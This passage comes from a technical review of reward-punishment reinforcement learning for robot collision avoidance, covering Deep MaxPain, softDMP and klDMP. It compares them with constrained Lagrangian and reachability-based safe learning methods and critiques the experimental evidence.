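At 50 moves from the goal, one step of progress raises DQN's value by about 0.003, which a small error in the network could hide. The same step raises the reward channel's value by about 0.03. The longer reward horizon could therefore explain some of any difference in route length. Separate discount factors are a benefit of having two channels, but testing a DQN with γ = 0.99 would show how much of the gain needs a second channel.

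### The trial on a physical robot

The 2021 paper also includes a test with a real Turtlebot3 Waffle Pi in an L-shaped maze, a corridor with one bend. Its abstract again reports an improvement but gives no figures. Wang and Uchibe's 2024 and 2026 papers use only simulation and don't give the physical trial's baseline, number of runs, route lengths or collision rate.

This appears to be the only published test of Deep MaxPain on a physical robot, so claims about how MaxPain performs on real robots depend heavily on it. For example, Ananth (2024) writes in *Integrating Neural Pathways for Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* that MaxPain improves obstacle avoidance for real-world robotics. An L-maze test can show that the system works with real sensors, motors and walls. It is weaker evidence about safety because the maze has no junctions, doorways or choice between a quick, tight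 route and a slower, wider one.

A physical test also involves problems that a simulator can leave out. Gazebo can report every contact exactly, but a real robot has to detect a bump with a sensor or infer one from a very small distance reading. If it misses some bumps, the pain network learns to underestimate the danger of walls. Wheels also slip, and every collision during learning causes wear.

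An earlier physical test of two channels was not encouraging. Okada's office robot, which had no worst-case backup, collided in three of ten runs. A convincing test of Deep MaxPain would run it and a well-tuned single-value learner many times on the same robot, in a maze with a risky shortcut, and count collisions during and after learning.

### Ananth's objection to a fixed temperature

Ananth criticises the 2021 system for using a fixed temperature to decide how much pain matters. He argues that how people weigh pain against reward depends on what has happened before. He proposes replacing the temperature with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next and could set the balance based on recent events.

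The objection is partly right. Under the softmax rule, the weight changes with V⁺ and |V⁻|, so the robot already gives pain more weight near a wall. But the temperature (1/β in the formula above) stays the same, and the rule uses no information about the past apart from what the networks have learned. Suppose a wheel starts to slip and the robot hits three walls in a minute. The weight at a given spot stays almost the same, because three bumps barely change the pain network. A recurrent network could make the robot more cautious straight away.

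Choosing a training objective for the recurrent network is difficult. If it is trained to maximise reward minus punishment, the designer has to choose how many bumps a goal is worth, the same trade-off as in the single-value learner. The network might also learn to ignore pain whenever that raises the total. Training it only to minimise collisions would favour a robot that never moves. Ananth doesn't say which objective the network would use.

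The proposal has no results yet. Ananth plans to compare the new system with MaxPain and with an ordinary single-value learner in two-dimensional mazes, measuring how many episodes each needs to converge and how well it avoids walls. He would then add hazards such as pits that kill the agent, which would be a hard test of the worst-case backup because it can rank a fatal fall as better than endless scraping.

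### Two channels for continuous movement

Deep MaxPain chooses from a short list of actions, but many robots have motors that accept any value within a range. In *Reward-punishment actor-critic algorithm applying to robotic non-grasping manipulation* (2019), Taisuke Kobayashi and colleagues developed a two-channel learner for such robots and applied it to moving objects without gripping them. An actor-critic learner has one part that predicts values and another that outputs actions directly, so it doesn't have to compare every possible action.

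A worst-case backup is harder to use here. With five actions, the learner can pick the lowest of five pain values, but with nine joints that can each move by any amount, it would have to search for the most painful combination of movements at every update or train a separate policy to find it.

In the 2025 version, Takahashi and colleagues split the signal into reward and punishment and mix two policies with the 2021 softmax rule, but they leave out the worst case. Each policy seeks the best result in its own channel, so the punishment policy already avoids pain and doesn't need to be flipped. Unlike Deep MaxPain's pain value, its prediction fades as the robot learns to pass a wall safely. Kobayashi's design should therefore be less prone to getting stuck, but it gives less warning of how bad a mistake would be.

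To deal with unequal signal scales, they use a training method that keeps each policy close to the mixture, so that a policy with little control can still learn from the other's experience. They also make the learner respond partly to the ratio between the old and new predictions, as human perception does under the Weber–Fechner law, rather than only to the difference, as in ordinary learning. When the rule responds only to the ratio, correcting a predicted pain from 0.2 to 0.1 has the same effect as correcting one from 2 to 1. The learner therefore keeps learning to avoid small punishments after it has learned to avoid large ones.

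They first tested this on a simulated pendulum, with 50 runs per setting, a reward for holding the pendulum upright and a punishment for moving it. Applying the ratio rule strongly to both channels slowed reward learning but limited the temporary rise in punishment during training. Applying it strongly to punishment and only weakly to reward kept most of this benefit without slowing reward learning much.

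The second task used D'Claw, a robot with three fingers that turn a valve. The reward depended on how far the valve turned, and the punishment on how far the finger joints moved from their starting posture. In 20 simulated runs per setting, applying the ratio rule only to punishment gave the best final results and sped up reward learning, possibly because the fingers stayed in a more useful range.

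On the real D'Claw, they trained five policies with the ratio rule in both channels and five without it, then tested each policy ten times. The valve stopped within 45 degrees of the target in 41 of 50 tests with the rule and 35 of 50 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, especially since each set of 50 tests came from only five trained policies. Punishment was slightly worse with the rule. They suggest that the robot may have favoured the reward policy because the reward signal's scale was much larger, an imbalance they had warned about.

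Unlike the L-maze trial, this hardware test has published numbers. But both sets of policies used separate reward and punishment channels, so comparing them tests the ratio rule, not whether two channels are better than one. The punishment was for awkward finger positions, so the test is also weak evidence of how well a robot would avoid collisions.

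## Softer and coupled versions of the two channels

Deep MaxPain's pain network has to learn what would happen if the robot kept taking its most painful action. But the robot avoids pain, so its replay buffer fills with safe driving and contains few painful experiences. Wang and Uchibe addressed this shortage in 2024 with softDMP, which also replaced the maximum and minimum in the backups with softer versions. In June 2026 they followed it with klDMP, in which the reward and pain policies influence each other during learning.

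### Too few painful moves

As the robot gets better at avoiding walls, it makes fewer painful moves to learn from. Wang and Uchibe compare this to offline reinforcement learning, where a learner has only a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try the missing actions.

A shortage of painful experience can also undo what a network has already learned. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed that DQNs periodically return to catastrophes they had learned to avoid. After a long safe spell, newer experience pushes the accidents out of the buffer, and further training changes the predictions that kept the agent away. A larger penalty doesn't help once the buffer holds no examples of it. Lipton and colleagues added a second network that predicts the chance of a catastrophe within the next few steps. They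 drew half of each of its training batches from a store of danger states and half from a store of safe ones, so it kept training on dangerous examples. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains simulated four-legged robots in a similar way, drawing a fixed share of every batch from a buffer of unsafe moves, however rare falls become.

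Wang and Uchibe also keep two buffers, but they sort moves by the action taken instead of the outcome. For each move they calculate

D = π⁻(a|s) / [ π⁻(a|s) + π⁺(a|s) ]

where π⁻ is the pain-seeking policy and π⁺ is the reward policy. The move goes into the pain buffer with probability D and otherwise into the reward buffer. Each network trains only on its own buffer.

Suppose a robot is beside a wall in the U-maze. Hitting the wall has a pain value of −1, moving along it has −0.9, and stepping away has −0.81. At a temperature of 0.1, these values give the pain-seeking policy below. The reward policy is invented and assumes a goal further along the wall.

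| Action | Pain-seeking policy | Reward policy | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the wall | 66% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Move along the wall | 24% | 80% | 0.23 |
| Step away | 10% | 10% | 0.50 |

Suppose 100 moves from this spot include 2 bumps, 78 moves along the wall and 20 steps away. About 30 of the 100 moves go into the pain buffer, and bumps make up nearly 6% of those, compared with 2% of all the moves. The pain network is therefore trained on bumps about three times as often, although the robot hasn't bumped into the wall any more often.

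When sorting by action, each buffer keeps the true odds of getting hurt for any given move, because D doesn't depend on what the move led to. Sorting by outcome distorts those odds. If one stored state in twenty is a danger state, drawing half of every batch from the danger store makes a 1% risk look like about 16%.

But sorting by action handles new hazards badly. Suppose a robot drives into a glass door. The reward policy gave that move a probability of 90%, and the pain-seeking policy, which had not yet learned that hitting the door causes pain, gave it 20%. D is then 0.18, so the collision will probably go into the reward buffer and the pain network won't be trained on it, even though the first collisions with a new hazard are the most important ones for its training.

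Very sharp policies cause another problem. If the pain-seeking policy almost always picks the worst action, the pain buffer will hold few safe moves, even though the pain-avoiding policy has to rank those too. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes the reverse case, where a safety network trained only on a safety policy's own cautious actions has few examples of the actions a robot needs for its task, such as dragging a bag along a table.

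### From maximum to minimum with one setting

The softer backup in softDMP uses an operator called mellow-max, which Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed as a replacement for the maximum. For n actions, it is

MM(Q) = (1/η) log [ (1/n) Σ exp(η Q(s, a)) ]

where the sum runs over the actions. As η grows towards infinity, the result approaches the highest value, and as η approaches zero it becomes the plain average. Wang and Uchibe extended the range to negative numbers, where the result moves down towards the lowest value. These are the results for the same spot beside the wall, with five actions worth −1, −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.81:

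| η | Result |
|---|---|
| −∞ (minimum) | −1 |
| −100 | −0.984 |
| −10 | −0.920 |
| 0 (mean) | −0.902 |
| 10 | −0.885 |
| 100 | −0.826 |
| ∞ (maximum) | −0.81 |

The effect of η depends on how far apart the values are. Here they differ by about 0.1, so η = 10 gives a result close to their mean. With five actions, the result is always within log(5)/η of the true maximum. This bound is 0.16 at η = 10 and 0.0016 at η = 1000.

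softDMP uses a positive η for the reward backup and a negative one for the pain backup. With infinite settings, it becomes Deep MaxPain again. The same settings also act as the inverse temperatures of the two policies.

A more familiar way to soften a maximum is to average the values using softmax probabilities as weights. Asadi and Littman showed that this can fail even in a problem with two states. With their settings, the averaged backup had two stable solutions, and SARSA kept jumping between them. Mellow-max can't have two stable solutions, because its result never changes by more than the largest change in the action values. The argument that pain values settle therefore applies to softDMP's backups too, if it stores the values in a table.

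Mellow-max also follows from having the agent maximise its reward minus a penalty for decisiveness. The penalty is 1/η times the KL divergence between the agent's policy and a purely random one, which measures how far the policy is from random. Ruling out an action makes the policy less random, so it increases the penalty. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, found that this penalty keeps a single-channel learner away from a cliff. Near the edge, the agent has to rule out the downward move at every step, while further away a random move does little harm. During learning, their agent avoided the cliff even better than a version of SARSA. They gradually reduced the penalty, so their agent started cautiously and became bolder as its estimates improved, whereas softDMP keeps η fixed.

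### Punishment at both ends of a row

Wang and Uchibe tested fifteen values of η, from −∞ to ∞, on a row of 21 squares. The two end squares carried a punishment of 0.1. The agent could move left, move right or stop, and no square ended the run.

The negative settings carried the punishment well into the row, and the slope from the ends to the middle became steeper as η approached −∞. The positive settings carried very little of it, although a softer maximum made the values bend more near the ends than a harder one did. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a punishment for every step spent on an end square, the values work out as follows:

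| Steps from the nearest end | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.43 | −0.1 |
| 1 | −0.9 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.81 | −0.14 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.59 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.35 | −0.003 | 0 |

Each step away from the end shrinks the punishment to 90% of its previous size under the minimum and to about 57% under the mean. The mean therefore gives a clear warning within a few squares of danger and almost none further away. This may be more useful for a robot that only needs some clearance from walls, because it leaves the middle of a room nearly free of predicted pain.

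The experiment covers only learned values. The row has no goal, so it can't show whether a softer setting would help a robot through a narrow doorway.

### softDMP in the robot mazes

Wang and Uchibe then trained a simulated Turtlebot3 in the three mazes from the Deep MaxPain study, with five runs per method in each maze. They tried soft Q-learning (SQL), the single-channel method, with five values of η between 0 and 10,000. They tried softDMP with the same five sizes of η, once with two buffers and once with one. All the two-channel methods used the hard-max rule to choose between policies. For each maze, Wang and Uchibe show the best setting of each method:

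| Maze | SQL | softDMP, two buffers | softDMP, one buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-maze | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| T-maze | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Three rooms | 0 | 1000 | 10 |

The softened methods generally beat DQN and the original Deep MaxPain, and two buffers usually worked better than one. In the three-room maze, however, the version with two buffers took shorter routes but had more collisions than the version with one. The extra collisions are a poor result because this was the hardest maze and separate buffers were meant to improve the learning of pain.

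With two buffers, route lengths in that maze fell steeply at first, rose again in the middle of training and then settled. Wang and Uchibe think the separate buffer helped the pain network learn quickly early on. Once the robot was mostly heading for the goal, fewer useful experiences reached the pain buffer, and the network may have overfitted to those it had. By the end, the hard-max rule mostly selected the reward policy, so errors in the pain network mattered less. If this is right, the second buffer makes better use of painful experience when it is available, but doesn't prevent a shortage of it later in training.

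It is less clear how much the softer backup itself contributed. At η = 1000, each backup differs from Deep MaxPain's by at most 0.0016, while the penalty for a collision is 0.5. Even accumulated over an endless route, this difference would lower a reward value by at most 0.16, compared with a reward of 5 for reaching the goal. Chance may explain part of the gain at that setting, since softDMP's setting could be chosen from five and Deep MaxPain had only one. The backups with η = 10 and η = 100 are noticeably softer, so their results are better evidence for softening.

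### A single channel that avoids walls

SQL did best with η = 0 in all three mazes, and in the T-maze and the three-room maze it avoided collisions very well. This is awkward for the two-channel approach because the learner had one value for each action, one discount factor and no separate treatment of pain.

With η = 0, the backup averages over all next actions, so each value describes what would follow if the robot moved at random from then on. A robot moving at random beside a wall will soon hit it, which lowers the value of going there. Wang and Uchibe argue that the mean avoids the problems of both the maximum, which favours the shortest route whatever the danger, and the minimum, which favours the safest places too strongly.

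The mean also makes distant goals less attractive. In a long corridor where the robot can move forward, move back or stop, with a discount factor of 0.9, a goal worth 5 that is ten moves away has a value of about 0.02 under the mean and 1.94 under the maximum. Far from the goal, nearby walls therefore influence the robot's choices much more than the goal does. This fits Wang and Uchibe's 2026 experiments, in which SQL with η = 0 was much safer than DQN but took longer routes than the two-channel methods.

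An agent can act well by following the values of a random policy. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, for language models whose answers are either right or wrong, always choosing the action with the highest random-policy value is optimal. In that setting, a value above zero means that a correct answer is still possible. The proof doesn't apply to a maze with collision penalties, where a low value can also mean that a robot moving at random would collide on a route that a careful robot could use safely. Laroche and colleagues' bridge is an example, because random-policy values would make an agent avoid it. Fox and colleagues found a similar limit in grid worlds, where learning the random policy's values beat Q-learning early on but fell behind later.

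Zero was also the lowest setting that Wang and Uchibe tried for SQL. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running such experiments, recommends testing a wider range when the best setting is at the edge. A slightly negative η might have made the single channel even safer, but it would also have made distant goals even less attractive.

The result shows that a robot can get much of the safety without a second channel, but one channel isn't necessarily enough, because the two-channel methods had shorter routes. If DQN were the only baseline, a reader would credit the pain channel with an improvement that averaging over next actions can also produce.

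### Letting each policy guide the other

Up to this point, the two channels meet only when the robot chooses an action. klDMP couples them during learning. Instead of paying a cost for straying from random behaviour, each policy pays a cost for straying from the other policy, which serves as its prior:

π⁺(a|s) is proportional to π_avoid(a|s) × exp(η⁺ Q⁺(s, a))

π_avoid(a|s) is proportional to π⁺(a|s) × exp(|η⁻| Q⁻(s, a))

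Each policy starts from the other's action probabilities. The reward policy then raises the probabilities of rewarding actions, and the pain-avoiding policy lowers those of painful actions. A smaller η strengthens each policy's influence on the other.

Fox and colleagues had already suggested a prior that makes moving into a wall unlikely, and warned that a wrong prior can slow learning. Like klDMP, *Stabilizing Q Learning Via Soft Mellowmax Operator* (2020) replaced the equal weights in mellow-max with policy-like ones. It took those weights from the same values it was averaging, whereas klDMP takes them from the other channel and updates them during learning.

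Coupling can restore the compromise that Deep MaxPain loses by mixing policies. In the earlier example of a robot at a bend, an equal mix of the two policies took the wide turn only 39% of the time. If the reward policy uses the pain-avoiding policy as its prior, it takes the wide turn 93% of the time, the same as when the scaled values are added. If the pain-avoiding policy then uses this new reward policy as its prior, it takes the wide turn 94% of the time. The two policies now nearly match, so changing the mixing weight barely affects the robot's behaviour.

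But each round multiplies in the same preferences again. After one more round, the reward policy takes the wide turn 99.7% of the time, although the robot has learned nothing new. If the values stay fixed, the policies keep sharpening until they nearly always choose the action with the highest sum of scaled reward and pain values. Early in training, when the values are mostly wrong, this can lock the robot into a bad choice.

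Wang and Uchibe therefore soften each prior by mixing it with a random policy:

softened prior = ε × (1/n) + (1 − ε) × other policy

At ε = 0 the coupling has its full effect, and at ε = 1 the prior is random, as in softDMP. At the bend, the first round gives the reward policy these probabilities:

| Action | ε = 0 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.6 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the corner | 4% | 30% | 46% | 60% |
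| Take a wide turn | 93% | 68% | 52% | 39% |
| Stop | 4% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

### A worst case limited to likely moves

The priors also set the weight of each next action in the backups. In softDMP, every next action has the same weight, 1/n. In klDMP, the weights in the pain backup come from the reward policy, and those in the reward backup come from the pain-avoiding policy. A painful action therefore counts for less in the pain backup if the reward policy would rarely take it.

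The coupling could correct one of MaxPain's main faults, which is that pain values don't shrink with practice. The pain value of a familiar wall can now shrink as the reward policy learns to drive past it. A hazard on the preferred route still adds to the pain value, because the reward policy is likely to take that route. In the door-frame example, the scraping route has the higher reward value, so its pain would enter the backup, whereas Fujita and colleagues' combined rule missed it.

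However, the pain can shrink too soon. Suppose a robot is close to a goal worth 1, where a good move has a reward value of 0.9 and hitting a wall has 0.81 because it wastes a move. At η⁺ = 1000, a reward policy that starts from a random prior hits the wall with a probability of roughly e⁻⁹⁰. If hitting the wall has a pain value of −0.1, the other actions have a pain value of 0, and η⁻ is −1000, the softened minimum is only −0.01. Nearly all of the pain disappears, even though the reward policy avoids the wall only because hitting it causes a delay. With ε = 0.3 and five actions, hitting the wall keeps a weight of at least 0.06, and the softened minimum is −0.097.

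### klDMP in the grid worlds

Wang and Uchibe first studied the coupling in the 9×9 U-maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a punishment of 0.1 for a collision. They trained a reward-seeking agent and a pain-avoiding agent separately, then used each finished policy as a fixed prior for the other channel. The reward policy kept taking the shortcut when η⁺ was large, but its route became more cautious as η⁺ fell. Reducing the magnitude of η⁻ made the pain-avoiding policy more goal-directed. The coupling therefore works as intended when both priors are already good.

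When both channels learned together with η⁺ = 1000 and η⁻ = −1000, full coupling caused the problem described above. The policies sharpened early, pain values failed to spread, and the agent took shortcuts and did little to avoid walls. At ε = 0.3, the pain values spread further and the agent moved more safely. Over five runs per setting, values of ε between 0.3 and 0.6 gave quick learning and few collisions, and the benefit was largest when the coupling was strong. Wang and Uchibe also report that partial softening worked better than a fully random prior. This matters for their case because if a fully random prior had worked best, the channels would have been better left uncoupled.

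They tested the buffers in a larger three-room maze of 36×19 squares. Learning was more stable with any buffer than when agents updated after each move and discarded the experience. Agents with two buffers learned fastest, took shorter routes and had fewer collisions. Under strong coupling, agents with one buffer or none often reverted to risky shortcuts, while agents with two did not. The reward values looked similar with one or two buffers, but the pain values mapped the walls more clearly with two. These results support separate buffers better than the mixed result from 2024 does, though the grid is much simpler than the robot's camera and lidar data.

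### Steadier collisions in the robot simulations

Wang and Uchibe compared klDMP with DQN, SQL and softDMP in the three Turtlebot3 mazes, again with five runs per method. All the methods learned to reach the goal. softDMP quickly reduced collisions early in training, but in the three-room maze its collision rate varied more, though its routes were efficient. klDMP learned slightly more slowly at first, but its collision rates were then steadier than softDMP's and its routes were competitive in length. Wang and Uchibe suggest that the coupling keeps the two channels consistent as their policies become more informative.

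The comparison favours klDMP partly because Wang and Uchibe chose its η and ε by trying different values on these tasks, while the other methods kept settings from the earlier study. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the same number of settings for every method and warns against untuned baselines. It gives the example of a freely available DQN program that looked much worse than a similar learner until the experimenters retuned it for the task.

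The 2026 paper also uses an odd setting for its softDMP baseline, η = 10,000, which it describes as the best from the 2024 study. But the best settings shown in 2024 were 1000, 100 and 1000 with two buffers, and 1000, 10 and 10 with one. At 10,000, softDMP is hardly soft, since its backups are within 0.0002 of Deep MaxPain's.

Five runs are few for a claim about steadiness. If "steadier" means less variation between runs, and results follow a bell curve, one method's standard deviation would have to be more than three times the other's for five runs of each to show a difference at the usual 5% level. Five runs can also miss rare failures. If one run in twenty goes badly wrong, there is a 77% chance that none of the five will.

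Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often small experiments rank algorithms wrongly. They ran four algorithms 250 times per setting on six simple tasks, then drew small samples from the results to simulate 10,000 papers that tuned their methods. With three runs, between 7% and 54% of the simulated papers got the ranking wrong, depending on the task. With ten runs, the range was 0% to 31%. The robot mazes are different tasks, but there is no obvious reason to expect five runs to be much more reliable there.

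The coupling in the robot experiments was also very weak. With η = 1000, ε = 0.6 and five actions, every action has a prior probability between 0.12 and 0.52. The prior can therefore offset a difference in value of at most log(0.52/0.12)/1000, or about 0.0015. A collision carries a penalty of 0.5, and one move of progress is worth about 0.04 when the goal is 20 moves away. The other policy can decide between actions of nearly equal value, but it can't move the robot off a route that is clearly better by the robot's own values. It could matter more early in training, when the reward values are all close to zero, but errors in the networks would probably be larger than 0.0015 then.

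If klDMP is steadier, the coupling may not be the main cause. klDMP's networks also have separate policy outputs, which softDMP's lack, and these could smooth out sudden changes in behaviour. The most informative test would compare klDMP at ε = 0.6 with the same network at ε = 1, with η at 1000 in both. Only the coupling would differ, and the ε = 1 version would amount to softDMP at the setting that did best in two of the three mazes in 2024.

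All the results for softDMP and klDMP come from simulation, where a robot can hit a wall thousands of times to fill its pain buffer. A real robot would have to get that experience from collisions that might damage it, or from a simulator.

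## MaxPain compared with constrained and reachability-based safe learning

MaxPain makes a robot safer by reducing how often it hits walls as it learns, but it sets no limit on collisions and guarantees nothing about any single run. Other methods start from an explicit limit on harm, or from a set of situations the robot must never enter. According to Wang and Uchibe (2026), safe reinforcement learning focuses on preventing failures, often with theoretical or probabilistic guarantees, while reward-punishment learning focuses on using failures as information.

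That describes the aims of the two approaches better than their practice. Many agents with an explicit limit learn to stay within it by first exceeding it, and some methods that identify unsafe situations learn from recorded collisions.

### A budget for harm

A constrained Markov decision process gives each step a cost as well as a reward, for example a cost of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a budget d, and the learner looks for the policy π that solves

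maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the average total reward and J_c the average total cost. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has two policies and a budget of 8. One policy, which we can call fast, earns 90 at a cost of 12. The other, careful, earns 70 at a cost of 5. An ordinary learner prefers the fast policy, but only the careful one is within the budget.

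Most constrained learners turn this into a problem with an adjustable penalty, known as the Lagrangian form. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost, measured in reward. In the exercise, the careful policy scores higher once λ exceeds 20/7, or about 2.86. The designer doesn't have to work this out, because the learner adjusts λ from experience. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, use the rule

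λ ← λ + η (measured cost − d) / d

and keep λ between zero and a maximum. Suppose λ starts at 0, the step size η is 0.05, and the learner changes policy as soon as λ passes 2.86. The fast policy is 50% over budget, so each update adds 0.025, and the robot goes on using that policy for 115 updates. From then on λ hovers around 2.86. The learner uses the fast policy three-sevenths of the time, which brings the average cost to exactly 8.

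The learner has met its budget, yet three episodes in seven still have a cost of 12, and early in training every episode had that cost. Similarly, Simsir and colleagues prove that their rule keeps the long-run average of the measured cost within the budget, provided λ never reaches its maximum, but they note that this doesn't make each policy or episode safe.

The result also depends on the update rule. In one experiment, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) added 0.01 to λ after each episode that broke the limit and subtracted 0.01 after every other episode. In the exercise, that rule would settle where half the episodes use the fast policy, giving an average cost of 8.5, which is over budget.

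The obvious budget for collisions is zero, but then the multiplier λ can rise and never come back down, because costs can't fall below zero. Rao and colleagues tested learners with a permitted cost of zero on eleven simulated control tasks, most of them involving walking or running robots, while an adversary disturbed the robot. Two standard constrained learners, PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian, had an average cost above zero on eleven and nine of the tasks, respectively.

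### The multiplier and the mixing weight

MaxPain's mixing weight w also sets how heavily harm counts against reward. Lowering w has the same effect as multiplying every penalty by (1 − w)/w, so a multiplier of 2.86 corresponds to a w of about 0.26. But a constrained learner keeps adjusting λ until the measured harm meets the set limit, while in MaxPain the designer fixes w. Deep MaxPain's automatic weights vary from place to place, but they depend on the sizes of the learned values, not on the robot's collision record.

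Like MaxPain, the two Lagrangian learners used as baselines in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) learn two separate estimates, in their case of reward and cost. The cost estimate is of what the current policy will incur, so it shrinks as the robot improves, and the learner can compare it with a budget. MaxPain's pain value can't be used this way, because it can be −0.9 in a corridor the robot always drives through cleanly.

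A designer could still limit MaxPain's collisions by counting them and lowering w whenever there are too many. This should be easy with Deep MaxPain, which needs no retraining when w changes. Simsir and colleagues already use a similar method, in which a learned value predicts danger and discourages the robot from approaching it, and the measured cost of whole episodes sets how strongly. With MaxPain, however, a low enough w leaves the robot waiting outside a narrow doorway, where it stays within any collision limit but never reaches the goal.

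### Whether the robot can still avoid harm

Reachability methods replace the budget with a set of failure states, such as being inside a wall or over an edge. A function h(s) gives the safety margin in each state, for example the distance to the nearest wall, and is negative in a failure state. The reachability value V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will meet from now on if it controls itself as well as possible. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the backup as

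V(s) = min { h(s), max V(s′) }

where the maximum is over the robot's actions. If V(s) is zero or above, the robot can still avoid failure. If it is negative, no action will save it.

Deep MaxPain's pain target, r⁻ + γ⁻ min Q⁻(s′, ·), assumes the robot will take the worst next action, whereas reachability assumes it will take the best. The pain target also adds up harm over time. Reachability counts only the worst moment, so it gives a robot that could hit the same wall forever no lower a value than one that could hit it once.

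Two examples illustrate the effect of this. In both, harm has a value of −1 and ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the first, a robot carries a fragile load in a long corridor one square wide. It moves one square at a time and can stop at any time, but touching either wall breaks the load.

In the second, a robot is heading for an edge at three squares per step. On each step it can slow down by one square per step, hold its speed or speed up by one, and it then moves at the new speed. If it brakes on every step, it moves two squares, then one, and then stops, so it needs three free squares ahead. With only two, it will go over the edge whatever it does.

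| Situation | Action | Worst-case pain | Best-case pain | Harm still avoidable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Turn into a wall | −1 | −1 | No |
| Corridor | Drive on or stop | −0.9 | 0 | Yes |
| Edge, two free squares | Hold speed or accelerate | −1 | −1 | No |
| Edge, two free squares | Brake | −0.9 | −0.9 | No |
| Edge, three free squares | Accelerate | −1 | −1 | No |
| Edge, three free squares | Hold speed | −0.9 | −0.9 | No |
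| Edge, three free squares | Brake | −0.9 | 0 | Yes |

The corridor and the edge with two free squares have the same worst-case pain value, −1, although a robot in the corridor is safe if it drives properly and a robot at the edge is certain to fall. Comparing the actions' values doesn't distinguish the two places either, because the better action is 0.1 above the worse one in both. That gap separates a safe move from a collision in the corridor, but reflects only a one-step delay before the fall at the edge.

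This confusion does no harm in those two states, since the robot picks the best available action anyway. It matters with three free squares, the last point at which braking can save the robot. Holding speed there makes a fall unavoidable, but the pain channel gives both actions a value of −0.9, because after either one the worst next action takes the robot over the edge.

The reward channel can make up for this if the robot knows of a goal it can reach after stopping. Assuming there is no reward to collect on the way down, braking then has a positive reward value and holding speed has none, so the robot brakes. Before it has found any goal, neither channel favors braking.

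The best-case pain backup does separate states where the robot can still avoid harm from those where it can't, since its value is 0 only in the former. In the U-maze it was 0 for every square and gave no useful warning, because the agent there could always stop. Once a robot has momentum, harm is unavoidable from some states, and a best-case prediction identifies them. The maze experiments hardly test this, because they use a small, slow robot that chooses from a few preset movements.

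Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, learned a reachability value for a car approaching an obstacle on a slippery road. As the car's speed rose from 10 to 15 metres per second, the unsafe region grew, mainly in front of the obstacle. With their friction coefficient of 0.3, that increase in speed lengthens the braking distance from about 17 to 38 metres.

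Reachability analysis has the opposite weakness because it assumes perfect control from the current state onward. It classes the narrow corridor as safe, but a robot that chose its moves as randomly as the agents in Fujita and colleagues' grids would hit a wall there on about 12% of its steps. The worst-case pain value is a more relevant warning for a robot that is still learning or steers poorly.

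Simsir and colleagues' danger prediction lies between the two. It estimates what will happen if the robot keeps behaving as it does now, and gives more weight to a first collision that comes sooner. With their discount factor of 0.9, the predicted danger is 0.58 for a robot that hits something on 12% of its steps. If training cuts that rate to 0.1%, the predicted danger falls to 0.01, whereas MaxPain's pain value would not change. In practice, the prediction lags somewhat behind the robot's behaviour because Simsir and colleagues train it on stored experience from older policies.

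### What reachability methods need

The classical reachability calculation needs a model of how the robot moves and a safety margin for every state. A bump sensor reports only whether there is contact, so *ShieldVLA* (2026) first had to convert a simulated robot's contact signal into a graded margin. MaxPain can use the contact signal directly.

Learning the value from data removes the need for an exact model, but the data must again include failures. Jiang and colleagues had five professional drivers carry out more than 300 avoidance tests in a real car, and about 35% of the trajectories in their dataset were collisions. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a good estimate takes many samples, which makes safety hard to guarantee while a robot is still learning from a limited number of attempts.

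Another difficulty is that several influential learned versions are correct only if the environment and the policy are both deterministic, as Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) point out in *To the Max*. Suppose a floor has a margin of 1 if the robot stays upright and −1 if it slips, and it slips 1% of the time. The average margin is 0.98, which looks safe. Methods that plan against the worst possible disturbance would give −1 and keep the robot off the floor. MaxPain also averages over random outcomes, so it has no advantage here.

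### Recent results

In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) trained one network to recognise safe states around any arrangement of obstacles. They started simulated drives from states that each method marked safe, let that method's safety controller steer, and counted collisions.

| Test | Jang and Xiao's method | Other learned methods |
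|---|---|---|
| Car that can steer but not stop, nine obstacle settings | 0% | Up to 14.6% |
| Quadrotor, three obstacle settings | 0.004–0.16% | 0.05–13.2% |

The low rates came with some caution, as among densely packed obstacles the network recognised only 79% of the quadrotor states that a reference calculation showed to be safe. The car had failures in three further settings, where more obstacles surrounded it than the network could handle separately. The method needs known equations of motion, and Jang and Xiao don't claim a formal guarantee for the trained network. The drives had no destination, so the figures measure how reliable the label "safe" is, but not how well a robot reaches a goal.

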